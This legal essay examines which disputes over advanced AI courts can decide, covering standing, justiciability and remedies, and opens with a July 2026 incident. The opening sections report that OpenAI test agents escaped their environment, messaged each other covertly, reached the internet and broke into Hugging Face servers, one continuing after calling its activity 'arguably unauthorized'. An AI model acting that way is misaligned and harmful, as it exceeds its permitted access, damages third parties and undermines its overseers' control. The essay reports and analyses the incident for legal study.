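# Which Questions About Advanced AI Courts Can Decide, and Who Should Decide the Rest

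## The questions and the institutions that could answer them

Lawyers call a question justiciable if it is fit for a court to decide. Whether a driver ran a red light is justiciable because there is a rule, a set of facts and somebody with a complaint. Whether a country should build more roads usually is not, so voters, legislators and highway officials decide it instead. Some disputes over advanced AI are justiciable and others are not, and some of the most important are very close calls. Most of the companies and lawsuits involved are American, so most of the tests come from American law. One event in July 2026 raised many of these disputes at once.

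### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published the first public account of the incident on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure, reached a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was.

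Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the system was its own. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the company's first explanation, that two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, attributes the main intrusion to the unreleased research model. Agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own) running on GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, though they copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

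OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using weaker safeguards than it puts on its products. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended to allow. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online, and over the next few days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. No human directed this. One agent wrote in its reasoning log that the activity was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on.

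OpenAI found out about the breach late, according to both outside reporting and its own account. According to a Reuters report relayed in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI says its first alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face went public. It also concedes that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet against the rules in late May. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have paged its security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI had by then tuned the monitor with hindsight.

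People disagree more about what the facts mean. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the rogue-machine story as a distraction from the real problem. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that some security researchers blame a misconfigured test environment. The difference would matter to a judge, because a system that nobody could have contained and a test environment that somebody set up wrongly point to different kinds of fault.

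Two lawsuits go further, but their additional claims are so far only allegations. A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, accuses OpenAI's staff of causing the access "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls that suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general sued in November, alleging that the attack was entirely foreseeable and that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

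### Who pays, how to contain, whether to build

The simplest question to come out of July is who should pay Hugging Face. The injury is past, the victim is known, and accountants can add up what it cost the company to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Courts have handled claims like this for centuries. As of late July, though, Hugging Face was not bringing one. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power, which developers and researchers would use to build defences.

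The break-in also made work for Hugging Face's users, whom the company advised to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This takes each user a few minutes, which is too little for anyone to hire a lawyer over. Such harm is called diffuse: it is large in total, but small, indirect or hard to trace for each person. The nonprofit suing OpenAI alleges diffuse harm on a wider scale. It accuses the company of pushing the costs of unsafe development onto everyone else, and cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

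A different question is how a developer must contain such agents the next time it tests them. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Evidence can help decide whether the limit should be 30 minutes or five, and whether the monitoring requirement should start at GPT-5.6 Sol or well below it. OpenAI found, for instance, that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. But the right thresholds will change with each generation of models, and somebody has to keep revising them. The same is true of the rules on what developers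 must disclose. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, took the incident as proof that information-sharing requirements need to improve.

Another question is whether anyone should build these systems at all. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that on November 12 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups put the July incident in the first paragraph of their complaint, but their main fear is catastrophic risk, the chance that AI will cause mass death or permanent loss of human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic, one of the five companies, warned that the entire insurance industry may be unable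 to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Suing for compensation after such an incident would not be much use.

The objection is about consent as well as size. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the larger risk. Deployment legitimacy concerns whether those who build or release an AI system have rightful authority to impose its risks on others. This is separate from whether the system is safe. A company might have no right to release a fairly safe system, and a legislature might properly authorise a dangerous one, as legislatures have done with nuclear power. The people exposed to the risks also disagree with one another. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue, whose company was the victim, argued against restricting releases and for giving more people access to capable models so that they can defend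 themselves.

Settling one of these questions leaves the others open. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face in full and still be running its tests badly. Even if it ran them perfectly, critics could still deny its right to build the systems it was testing.

### How each institution comes to decide

A court can act on an event such as the July break-in only after someone brings a case. In a civil case, a plaintiff files a complaint against a defendant and, in many courts, must show a personal stake in the outcome. Private people, companies, nonprofits and government lawyers can all start civil cases, but in the United States only the government can bring criminal ones. The two sides supply the evidence and arguments, and the judgment binds them. It affects everyone else indirectly, when an appeal court's reasoning becomes precedent for the courts below it.

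A civil court's main remedies are damages and injunctions. Damages are money, usually based on what the plaintiff has lost. An injunction orders a defendant to do something or to stop, and a defendant who disobeys risks fines or even jail for contempt. A judge can also grant a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are while the case goes on. Damages suit Hugging Face's repair bill, but the nonprofits want injunctions because they are worried about future harm.

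A legislature can act without an injured party. Any member can introduce a bill, and if it passes (and, in the American system, the president or governor signs it or the legislature overrides a veto), it governs everyone, not just the parties to a dispute. Legislatures can create new grounds for suing, ban an activity, tax it, or set up a body to supervise it. In 2025, for example, California barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Some gaps in the law can properly be filled only by a legislature. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, published by Mishcon de Reya, raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence. Britain's computer-misuse statute dates from 1990, long before such systems existed, and a judge should not invent that crime after the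 event. However, nothing forces a legislature to act. By August 2026 members of Congress from both parties had proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, but a proposal has no legal force unless it is enacted.

An agency is a body inside the executive branch whose powers come from statute. It can usually start work on its own initiative, in response to a petition, or because the statute requires it to. It typically publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. Depending on the statute, it may also inspect, license, fine or forbid. Courts can strike down actions that go beyond its statutory authority.

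An agency's power therefore depends on the laws the legislature has passed, some of them written for other purposes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, a tool for keeping sensitive goods from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public. Alan Rozenshtein, a Lawfare editor, has called this a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. Oversight can also come at the wrong stage. The administration had a policy of reviewing models for 30 days before release, but the July agents did their damage during testing, and most of it came from a model that had not been released.

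State attorneys general can investigate much as an agency does. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), for example, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24. But to force a company to change its conduct, state attorneys general generally have to go to court like any other plaintiff, as California's attorney general did.

The United States also has two sets of courts. Federal courts hear only cases that the Constitution and Congress assign to them, chiefly claims under federal law and disputes between citizens of different states with more than $75,000 at stake. State courts can hear nearly everything else, and many federal claims too. Each state makes its own rules about who may sue, and some are looser than the federal ones, which is one reason the choice of court matters so much to a nonprofit worried about AI. Both the suit over the July incident and the suit to halt new models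 went to California's state trial courts. A defendant can sometimes move a case to federal court, but only if the plaintiff could have filed it there.

### No power, poor judgment, no claim

People who oppose an AI lawsuit often argue that "this is not a matter for the courts". That can mean at least three things, with different consequences.

A court may lack the power to decide a question because the plaintiff has no personal stake in it or because the constitution leaves it to another branch of government. A judge who finds this dismisses the case without ruling on whether the defendant broke the law. The plaintiff, or a better-placed one, may be able to try again elsewhere.

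Saying that a court should not decide a question can mean that the court would decide it badly. Judges are generalists, they see the evidence that two parties choose to show them, and they cannot easily revise a standard every six months. Courts still regularly decide hard technical disputes over patents and medicines, and a court's lack of competence ends a case only where some legal doctrine allows it to. California has one, equitable abstention, which allows a judge to decline a case that would turn the court into an industry's regulator.

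Or it can mean that the plaintiff has no legal claim, because the court has the power to decide the case and finds that the defendant violated no right the law protects. This is a loss on the merits, and it normally bars the plaintiff from suing again over the same thing. It can happen very early, since a defendant may ask the judge to rule that the complaint shows no violation even if every fact it alleges is true. In the news, such a ruling looks like a threshold dismissal because both come before any trial, but it settles far more. People also often mistake a judge's decision to let a suit proceed past this stage for proof of the allegations, which the judge has only assumed to be true.

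Preston's *Justiciability issues in climate change litigation* traces the history of *Connecticut v. American Electric Power*, a climate case in which all three arguments appeared. Eight states and several environmental groups sued five power companies for an injunction capping their carbon emissions. In 2005 the trial court dismissed the case as a political question, one that the judiciary was "without power to resolve". The appeal court disagreed in 2009 and reinstated the case. In 2011 the Supreme Court left that finding undisturbed but ruled that the states had no claim, because the Clean Air Act had displaced the judge-made law they relied on. It also observed that an expert agency is better equipped than federal judges to set emission limits, which helped to explain why Congress's choice of an agency should prevail.

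Preston, chief judge of an environmental court in Australia, divides justiciability into what a court is capable of deciding and what it is appropriate for a court to decide. Power and competence tend to blur in the second part, since a judge who thinks elected officials would decide better may be tempted to conclude that only they are allowed to decide. Under Preston's stricter test, a dispute is unfit for a court if there are no legal principles for resolving it, not because it is politically controversial.

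The distinctions separate the questions from July fairly well. If Hugging Face sued for its losses, few people would doubt a court's power or ability to hear the case, and the dispute would be over the merits. For example, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder was an autonomous agent. If no person at OpenAI intended the access, Hugging Face could lose its claim under that statute even though the court had the power to hear it. A demand that a judge write containment rules for all future tests would mainly raise doubts about competence. A demand that a judge stop frontier development altogether would face all three objections, beginning with whether anyone can sue over a catastrophe that has not occurred.

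## Standing: when a feared catastrophe counts as an injury

Anyone who asks an American federal court to prevent an AI catastrophe must first show standing, a personal and concrete stake that the court can protect. The Constitution gives federal judges power over "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words as excluding people who only want to see the law obeyed. The usual statement of the test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff needs an injury in fact, meaning harm that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. That harm must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a court order must be likely to reduce it (redressability).

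The facts of *Lujan* show how literally the Court takes the word "imminent". A conservation group objected to American funding for projects abroad that threatened endangered animals. Two of its members had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back some day. Neither had made definite plans, and the Court held that hoping to return did not make their injury imminent.

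A past injury does not guarantee standing to seek an order preventing another. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man sought an injunction against police chokeholds after officers choked him unconscious during a traffic stop. He could sue for damages, but the Supreme Court held that he lacked standing to seek the injunction because he could not show that officers would probably choke him again. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face could sue in federal court over its July losses, but to get an order controlling OpenAI's future tests, it would have to show that the agents were likely to come back.

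People who fear a catastrophe cannot point to a past injury. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published in September 2026, asked whether anyone can sue before disaster strikes if the risk is real. Federal law has no special rule for such suits, so it depends on how judges apply the ordinary standing test to a harm that is uncertain and enormous.

### How likely a future injury must be

The strictest wording comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, a five-to-four decision of 2013. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to use it to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and it counted five things that would have to happen before these plaintiffs were injured. The government would have to target their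 contacts, use this law rather than another, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and pick up a conversation that included the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had begun flying abroad to talk in person and argued that the expense was already an injury. The Court answered that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

The fear of an AI catastrophe also depends on a chain of events. A developer has to train a model capable of mass harm, the model or one of its users has to attempt it, the safeguards have to fail, and everyone else has to fail to stop it in time. If each step had a 60% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be 13%. That is not "certainly impending", and spending their savings on a shelter would not give a worried person standing.

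In a footnote to *Clapper*, however, the Court admitted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, especially where the risk gave people good reason to spend money on avoiding it. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), all nine justices agreed that a plaintiff can show either a "certainly impending" injury or a "substantial risk" of one. An anti-abortion group feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns, and the Court let it sue although nobody had prosecuted it.

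The Court has never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial. In the law review note *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand reads the footnote in terms of expected value, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. On that reading, a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000. The Court has not adopted this reading, which would greatly help people who fear catastrophes because the size of the loss could make up for its low probability.

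Judges have already applied the "substantial risk" standard to AI. JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reports that Judge Colleen McMahon refused an injunction to news outlets whose articles OpenAI had used in training, because they had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would repeat their articles word for word. The training data contained so much other text that ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce any particular article. That reasoning helps a defendant when the harm would fall on a few people out of many, but not when it would fall on everyone.

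Opposing a policy is also not enough to give a plaintiff standing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged the agency's decision to relax its rules on an abortion drug that they did not prescribe. All nine justices found that they had no standing. As National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* explains, doctors cannot challenge looser safety rules just because more patients might be hurt, and an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for a campaign against a policy. The plaintiffs also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to hear the case. The ruling makes it harder for AI safety nonprofits to sue, since most of the losses they could claim are the costs of their advocacy.

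### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, ran into all of these rules when he sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, representing himself. He had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI, but the bills died early. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explained that he wanted OpenAI to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had itself endorsed, including an old promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research.

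Hunt brought five claims under state law. Three were product liability claims alleging that OpenAI designed its systems defectively, designed them negligently, and failed to warn people of the risks. The fourth was public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. The fifth relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which protects natural resources. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all five, arguing that Hunt had no sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from using a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

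Judge Jill Otake agreed about the injury in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), issued on September 17. She quoted Hunt's allegations that professional jobs in Hawaii "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misappropriate Hawaiian culture, emphasizing the verbs. She held that such harms were too speculative to be certainly impending. She also found the allegations conclusory, meaning that Hunt had asserted the harms without facts to show that they were coming, so stronger verbs alone would not have saved the complaint. Finally, she found the economic and social harms too vague to be concrete.

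Hunt had said nothing to show that the risks threatened him differently from other residents. He relied instead on his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy, citing Hawaii cases in which, he argued, such things had been enough. Otake replied that a plaintiff in federal court has to meet the stricter federal test, under which expertise does not create a personal stake. Among other cases, she cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a computer specialist had challenged the American military's ability to launch nuclear missiles on a computer's warning of an attack. The appeal court called his professional insight irrelevant.

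Hunt also failed on redressability. OpenAI pointed out that it was not the only company offering such systems in Hawaii, and Otake could not see how stopping one company would help if its rivals kept offering comparable products. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market and that *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court's 2007 climate case, had accepted a partial remedy. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had given the plaintiffs there a statutory right to challenge the agency, which Hunt lacked.

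Otake dismissed the public trust claim for good because the doctrine binds the state, not private companies. She let Hunt rewrite the other four claims. In a footnote, she left undecided OpenAI's argument that the case raised a political question, because the case had already failed and an amended complaint might change the argument.

Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI. On October 9 the judge told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). A week later, OpenAI repeated that possible future harms were not an injury and that an order against it alone would not cure them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

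The September ruling did not address a risk of death. Hunt's complaint recounted AI leaders' warnings about extreme risks, but the injuries Otake rejected were to jobs, tourism, language and democracy. She also applied the "certainly impending" wording without discussing "substantial risk". A plaintiff with evidence of a measurable danger to life would have grounds to distinguish the case, but would not yet have much of an answer on redressability.

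Otake also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which a proposed class of consumers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of training AI on stolen personal data. Mealey's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024) notes that they sued partly under California's unfair competition law, which the four advocacy groups also invoked in November 2026. In May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint in two pages. Brittain (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*, quotes him telling the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". That remark carries little weight on standing, because Chhabria's main objection was that the complaint ran to 204 pages and its digressions made the legal claims nearly impossible to assess. He allowed the plaintiffs to try again.

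### Small chances of serious harm

Environmental plaintiffs have got into federal court over risks far smaller than the ones that worry AI researchers. A striking example is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations. The EPA had let farmers keep using a pesticide that thins the ozone layer, letting through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. An expert for the NRDC expected the EPA's decision to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

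The court first dismissed the case because the extra risk to any member in any one year was trivial. Then the EPA's own expert explained that measuring the risk over a lifetime made more sense. On that basis, each person's chance of getting a non-fatal skin cancer from the rule was about 1 in 200,000 by the pesticide industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's. The NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer, and they reversed themselves. The outcome depended on which period the court used, because the same 1 in 200,000 risk, spread over 80 years, is only 1 in 16 million a year.

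The D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether every scientifically demonstrable increase in a deadly risk gives standing or whether the increase must reach some minimum. It noted that other appeals courts were divided, and it listed the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Hawaii, on the more generous side. The NRDC still lost, because the international decisions it accused the EPA of breaking were not law that an American court could enforce.

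Ten years earlier the same court had considered the size of the harm as well as its probability. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), the plaintiffs claimed that limits on logging would make forest fires more likely. The judges accepted the claim, reasoning that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show. This sliding scale is the most useful principle in the federal cases for plaintiffs worried about an AI catastrophe, because no injury is more drastic.

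The court retreated in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). A consumer group argued that a weak standard for tyre-pressure warning systems would lead to more road accidents. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion on the abortion drug, required the group to show that the standard substantially increased the risk of harm and that the resulting probability of harm was substantial. He wanted judges to read "substantial" very strictly because otherwise almost anyone could sue over almost any safety rule. The group failed the test and lost in 2008.

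In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court made standing harder still for large organisations to establish. It refused to infer from an organisation's size that some unidentified member would probably be harmed. The D.C. Circuit had made a similar inference from the NRDC's half a million members. A claim about an AI catastrophe might avoid this objection, since the catastrophe would threaten every member and the organisation could name any of them.

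### Two colliders' worth of fear and a glacial lake

The sliding scale is flawed because, when the harm is the end of the world, even an absurd theory about how it might happen could justify a lawsuit. Judges on both sides of the Atlantic have dealt with such a theory in cases about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that belongs to the European research organisation CERN.

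In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the federal court in Hawaii, which later heard Hunt's case, to stop American participation in CERN's collider project until an environmental review was done. They feared that the collider would produce tiny black holes or an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. In 2008 the judge dismissed the case without resolving the scientific dispute. The law on environmental reviews did not apply because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control the project. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 on grounds of standing. It held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury, and that because CERN ran the collider, any destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the lack of an American environmental review.

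Germany's Federal Constitutional Court turned down a similar complaint in February 2010. The complainant wanted the German government to use its position in CERN to prevent the experiments. However large the feared damage, the judges required a coherent account of how the experiments could conceivably cause it, and a general distrust of established physics did not qualify. This fits quite well with the sliding scale in *Mountain States*. A graver harm can lower the probability a plaintiff must prove, but it does not excuse the plaintiff from explaining the mechanism.

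People who fear AI have a stronger argument for standing than people who feared the collider. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, and CERN denied that there was any danger. AI has no comparable safety record, and its developers do not deny the danger. OpenAI called the July break-in a warning shot about losing control, and Otake observed in 2025 that the company did not appear to dispute that AI carried certain risks. But admitting that AI carries some risk does not prove that a particular model poses a particular risk.

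Even a well-established mechanism may not be enough if the probability is low. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house below a glacial lake that has grown as the glacier melts. He sued the German energy company RWE, asking it to pay a share of the cost of flood protection in line with its share of historical emissions, less than half a percent. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that German property law could in principle make a large emitter pay for such protection, even on another continent. But it dismissed his claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%.

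*Lliuya v. RWE* was decided on the merits, not on standing, but it is the closest a court has come to naming a probability that is too low. The experts expected any water that reached the house to be too shallow and slow to threaten its structure, so the 1% chance was of a fairly mild harm. The Hamm judges did not have to decide how to treat a 1% chance that everyone in the town would die.

### A risk that rises from 4% to 5%

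An invented example shows how these tests differ. Suppose one developer's next training run would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years from 4% to 5%, and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. Each person's risk of dying in it would then rise by one percentage point. Someone with no connection to the developer asks a court to stop the run.

| Test | What the judge would compare | Likely result |
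|---|---|---|
| "Certainly impending" (*Clapper*) | A 95% chance that the catastrophe does not happen | Fails |
| "Substantial risk" (*Driehaus*) | 5%, with no official minimum to set it against | Open |
| Expected value (Sand) | One point multiplied by the value of a life | Passes |
| Lifetime risk (*NRDC*) | An extra 1 in 100, against 1 in 200,000 | Passes |
| Sliding scale (*Mountain States*) | A small rise in the gravest possible harm | Passes |
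| Two-part test (*Public Citizen*) | The rise of one point, then the total of 5% | Doubtful |
| Coherent mechanism (German Constitutional Court) | The plaintiff's account of how the model would cause the harm | Passes if the account is detailed |
| Concrete threat (*Lliuya*) | About 14% over 30 years at the same rate, against 1% | Could pass |

American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they evaluate regulations. At that value, an extra 1% chance of dying is an expected loss of about $100,000 per person, much more than the amount at stake in many disputes that courts hear every day.

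The result under *Public Citizen* depends partly on how the lawyers describe the same numbers. The developer would say that the training run adds one percentage point to the risk, while the plaintiff would say that it makes the catastrophe a quarter more likely. Most of the 5% risk would remain without the developer. If the catastrophe happened, there would be only a one in five chance that this training run had caused it. That would normally be too low to win damages, although standing requires a weaker causal link than a final judgment does.

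The comparison with *NRDC* is also less favourable than it looks. If two to four extra cancers are expected among half a million people, somebody will very probably be hurt. One extra percentage point of catastrophic risk means an average of 5,000 extra deaths in a group of that size, but there is a 99% chance that the training run would make no difference to anyone and a 1% chance that it would kill the whole group. A judge who thought that the NRDC won because actual injuries were practically bound to occur could reject the comparison for that reason.

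The 4% and 5% figures also need a source. In *NRDC* both sides relied on the same quantitative model, built by the EPA's own expert. Estimates of AI risk have no such common basis. *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss's study of lawyers who work on threats to humanity's survival, collects several. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the next century at 1 in 10, while William MacAskill, another philosopher, suggests that the risk from all causes together is probably below 1%. Bliss adds that such figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. A plaintiff might therefore be able to prove that the danger is real but not that one company's training run adds a percentage point to it.

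An injunction would also have to lower the risk. If a rival would do a similar training run a few months later, stopping this one might lower the chance of catastrophe only from 5% to 4.9%. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could argue that the order would raise the risk. Hunt lost on a simpler version of this argument. Suing several companies at once, as the advocacy groups did in November, weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because American courts cannot reach some developers.

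### An injury that everybody shares

Otake's objection that the risks did not affect Hunt differently from his neighbours seems to defeat any suit over a risk to the whole human race. A plaintiff must show an injury that is particular to them, and in a global catastrophe nobody's would be. Federal courts call a complaint shared with the whole public a generalised grievance, and they usually leave it to the elected branches, on the reasoning that when everyone is affected, everyone can vote about it. Another worry is practical. If a shared risk gave every American standing, any of them could sue over any new AI model or any laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

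But an injury only has to be personal to be particular, even if many people share it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court said that a widely shared harm can be concrete, and gave the example of a large number of people suffering the same physical injury. The victims of a poisoned water supply would not lose standing because the whole city had drunk from it. Each person who died in an AI catastrophe would lose their own life, so Hunt's judge seems to have asked for too much on this point. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind her court, had accepted in *Juliana*, a climate suit by young Americans, that widely shared harm could injure the plaintiffs individually, although it dismissed their case for lack of a remedy.

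The reply works better for harm that has begun. The *Juliana* plaintiffs could describe flooded homes and lost water supplies, and people who drink poisoned water get sick. A future catastrophe has not yet affected anyone, so the plaintiff can rely only on its probability, which is the same for every citizen. Still, this is a doubt about whether the harm is imminent, since sharing the risk with eight billion others does not make it less likely to reach the plaintiff.

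The argument that voters can look after themselves is also incomplete, because most of the people who would lose their lives or their futures in a catastrophe cannot vote in American elections, and many have not been born. One of the people Bliss interviewed pointed out that future generations cannot weigh in. They cannot sue either, so allowing living people to sue for themselves would protect future generations only incidentally.

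Congress could make such cases easier to bring. The Supreme Court said in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that a person to whom Congress has given a procedural right to protect a concrete interest does not have to meet all the normal standards of redressability and immediacy. Hunt had no such right, but a future plaintiff would have one if Congress required an agency to review frontier training runs and allowed members of the public to challenge a careless review. That plaintiff would still need a concrete interest of their own, but would not have to prove that a proper review would have stopped the training run.

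## Remedies: what a court could order against developers or governments

A plaintiff who proves a serious danger still has to ask for an order that a judge can give. Federal courts check standing separately for each remedy sought, which is why the plaintiff in *Lyons* could sue for money but not for a ban on chokeholds. In several of the largest climate cases, judges accepted that the plaintiffs were being harmed and that the defendant was partly responsible, but dismissed the case because of the remedy the plaintiffs wanted.

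Judges consider whether an order would probably reduce the harm and whether a court has the power to make it. These two considerations conflict because a judge can easily make a modest order, but it may do little about the danger, while an order large enough to remove the danger may put the judge in charge of national policy.

Climate cases are the best guide to what courts could order in AI cases. In both fields many companies and countries contribute to a danger that threatens everyone, and legislatures have acted slowly. Climate plaintiffs have one advantage because scientists can measure emissions in tonnes but have no agreed measure of AI risk.

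### When a partial remedy is enough

*Massachusetts v. EPA* began when environmental groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and the groups sued with twelve states. The EPA argued that regulating American cars would make no real difference, especially since growing emissions from China and India would probably cancel out any reductions.

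In 2007, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that a remedy can be sufficient even if it only slows the harm. Massachusetts was losing coastal land to the rising sea, and American vehicles produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. The majority reasoned that agencies and legislatures do not usually solve huge problems all at once.

Lower courts have been reluctant to extend Massachusetts v. EPA. Congress had given the plaintiffs in that case a right to challenge the agency, so they only had to show some possibility that it would change its mind. Tamlyn Hunt had no such right. The majority also gave weight to Massachusetts being a state, which doesn't help a private person suing an AI company.

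The order was also modest. The Court required the EPA to give reasons based on the Clean Air Act for whatever it decided, but did not require it to regulate cars. In 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and in 2025 the Trump administration began reconsidering that finding. A plaintiff who wins this kind of order gets a new decision from the agency, which a later government can try to reverse.

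### A plan too big for a judge

In *Juliana v. United States*, twenty-one young people, an environmental organisation and a representative of future generations claimed a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They asked the court to order the federal government to stop promoting fossil fuels and to prepare a plan, subject to a judge's approval, to phase out emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

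The Ninth Circuit dismissed *Juliana v. United States* by two votes to one. Judge Hurwitz (2020) wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs had real injuries and enough evidence that federal policy was a substantial cause of them. But the plaintiffs' own experts had testified that ending every federal lease and subsidy would not stop carbon dioxide from rising. They thought the country needed to transform its whole energy system, with measures ranging from efficient light bulbs to hydrogen-powered aircraft.

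Even if a plan would have worked, the majority thought it was beyond a court's power, because it would require choices the Constitution leaves to elected officials, such as how much to spend on public transport and how fast to replace coal. The plaintiffs answered that the judge could order a plan and let the government fill it in. The Supreme Court had allowed something similar in *Brown v. Plata* (2011), when it upheld an order that California reduce its prison population to 137.5% of what the prisons were designed to hold, but let the state choose how. Hurwitz replied that a judge would eventually have to decide whether the climate plan was good enough, and might have to keep doing so for decades.

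In *Plata*, the judges had a percentage to check, and the state could count its own prisoners and release enough of them to meet it. In *Juliana*, the plaintiffs' experts also had a numerical target, which was to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide from more than 410 parts per million to 350. The majority's difficulty was that no order could produce that figure directly, since much of the gas came from other countries or was emitted decades ago.

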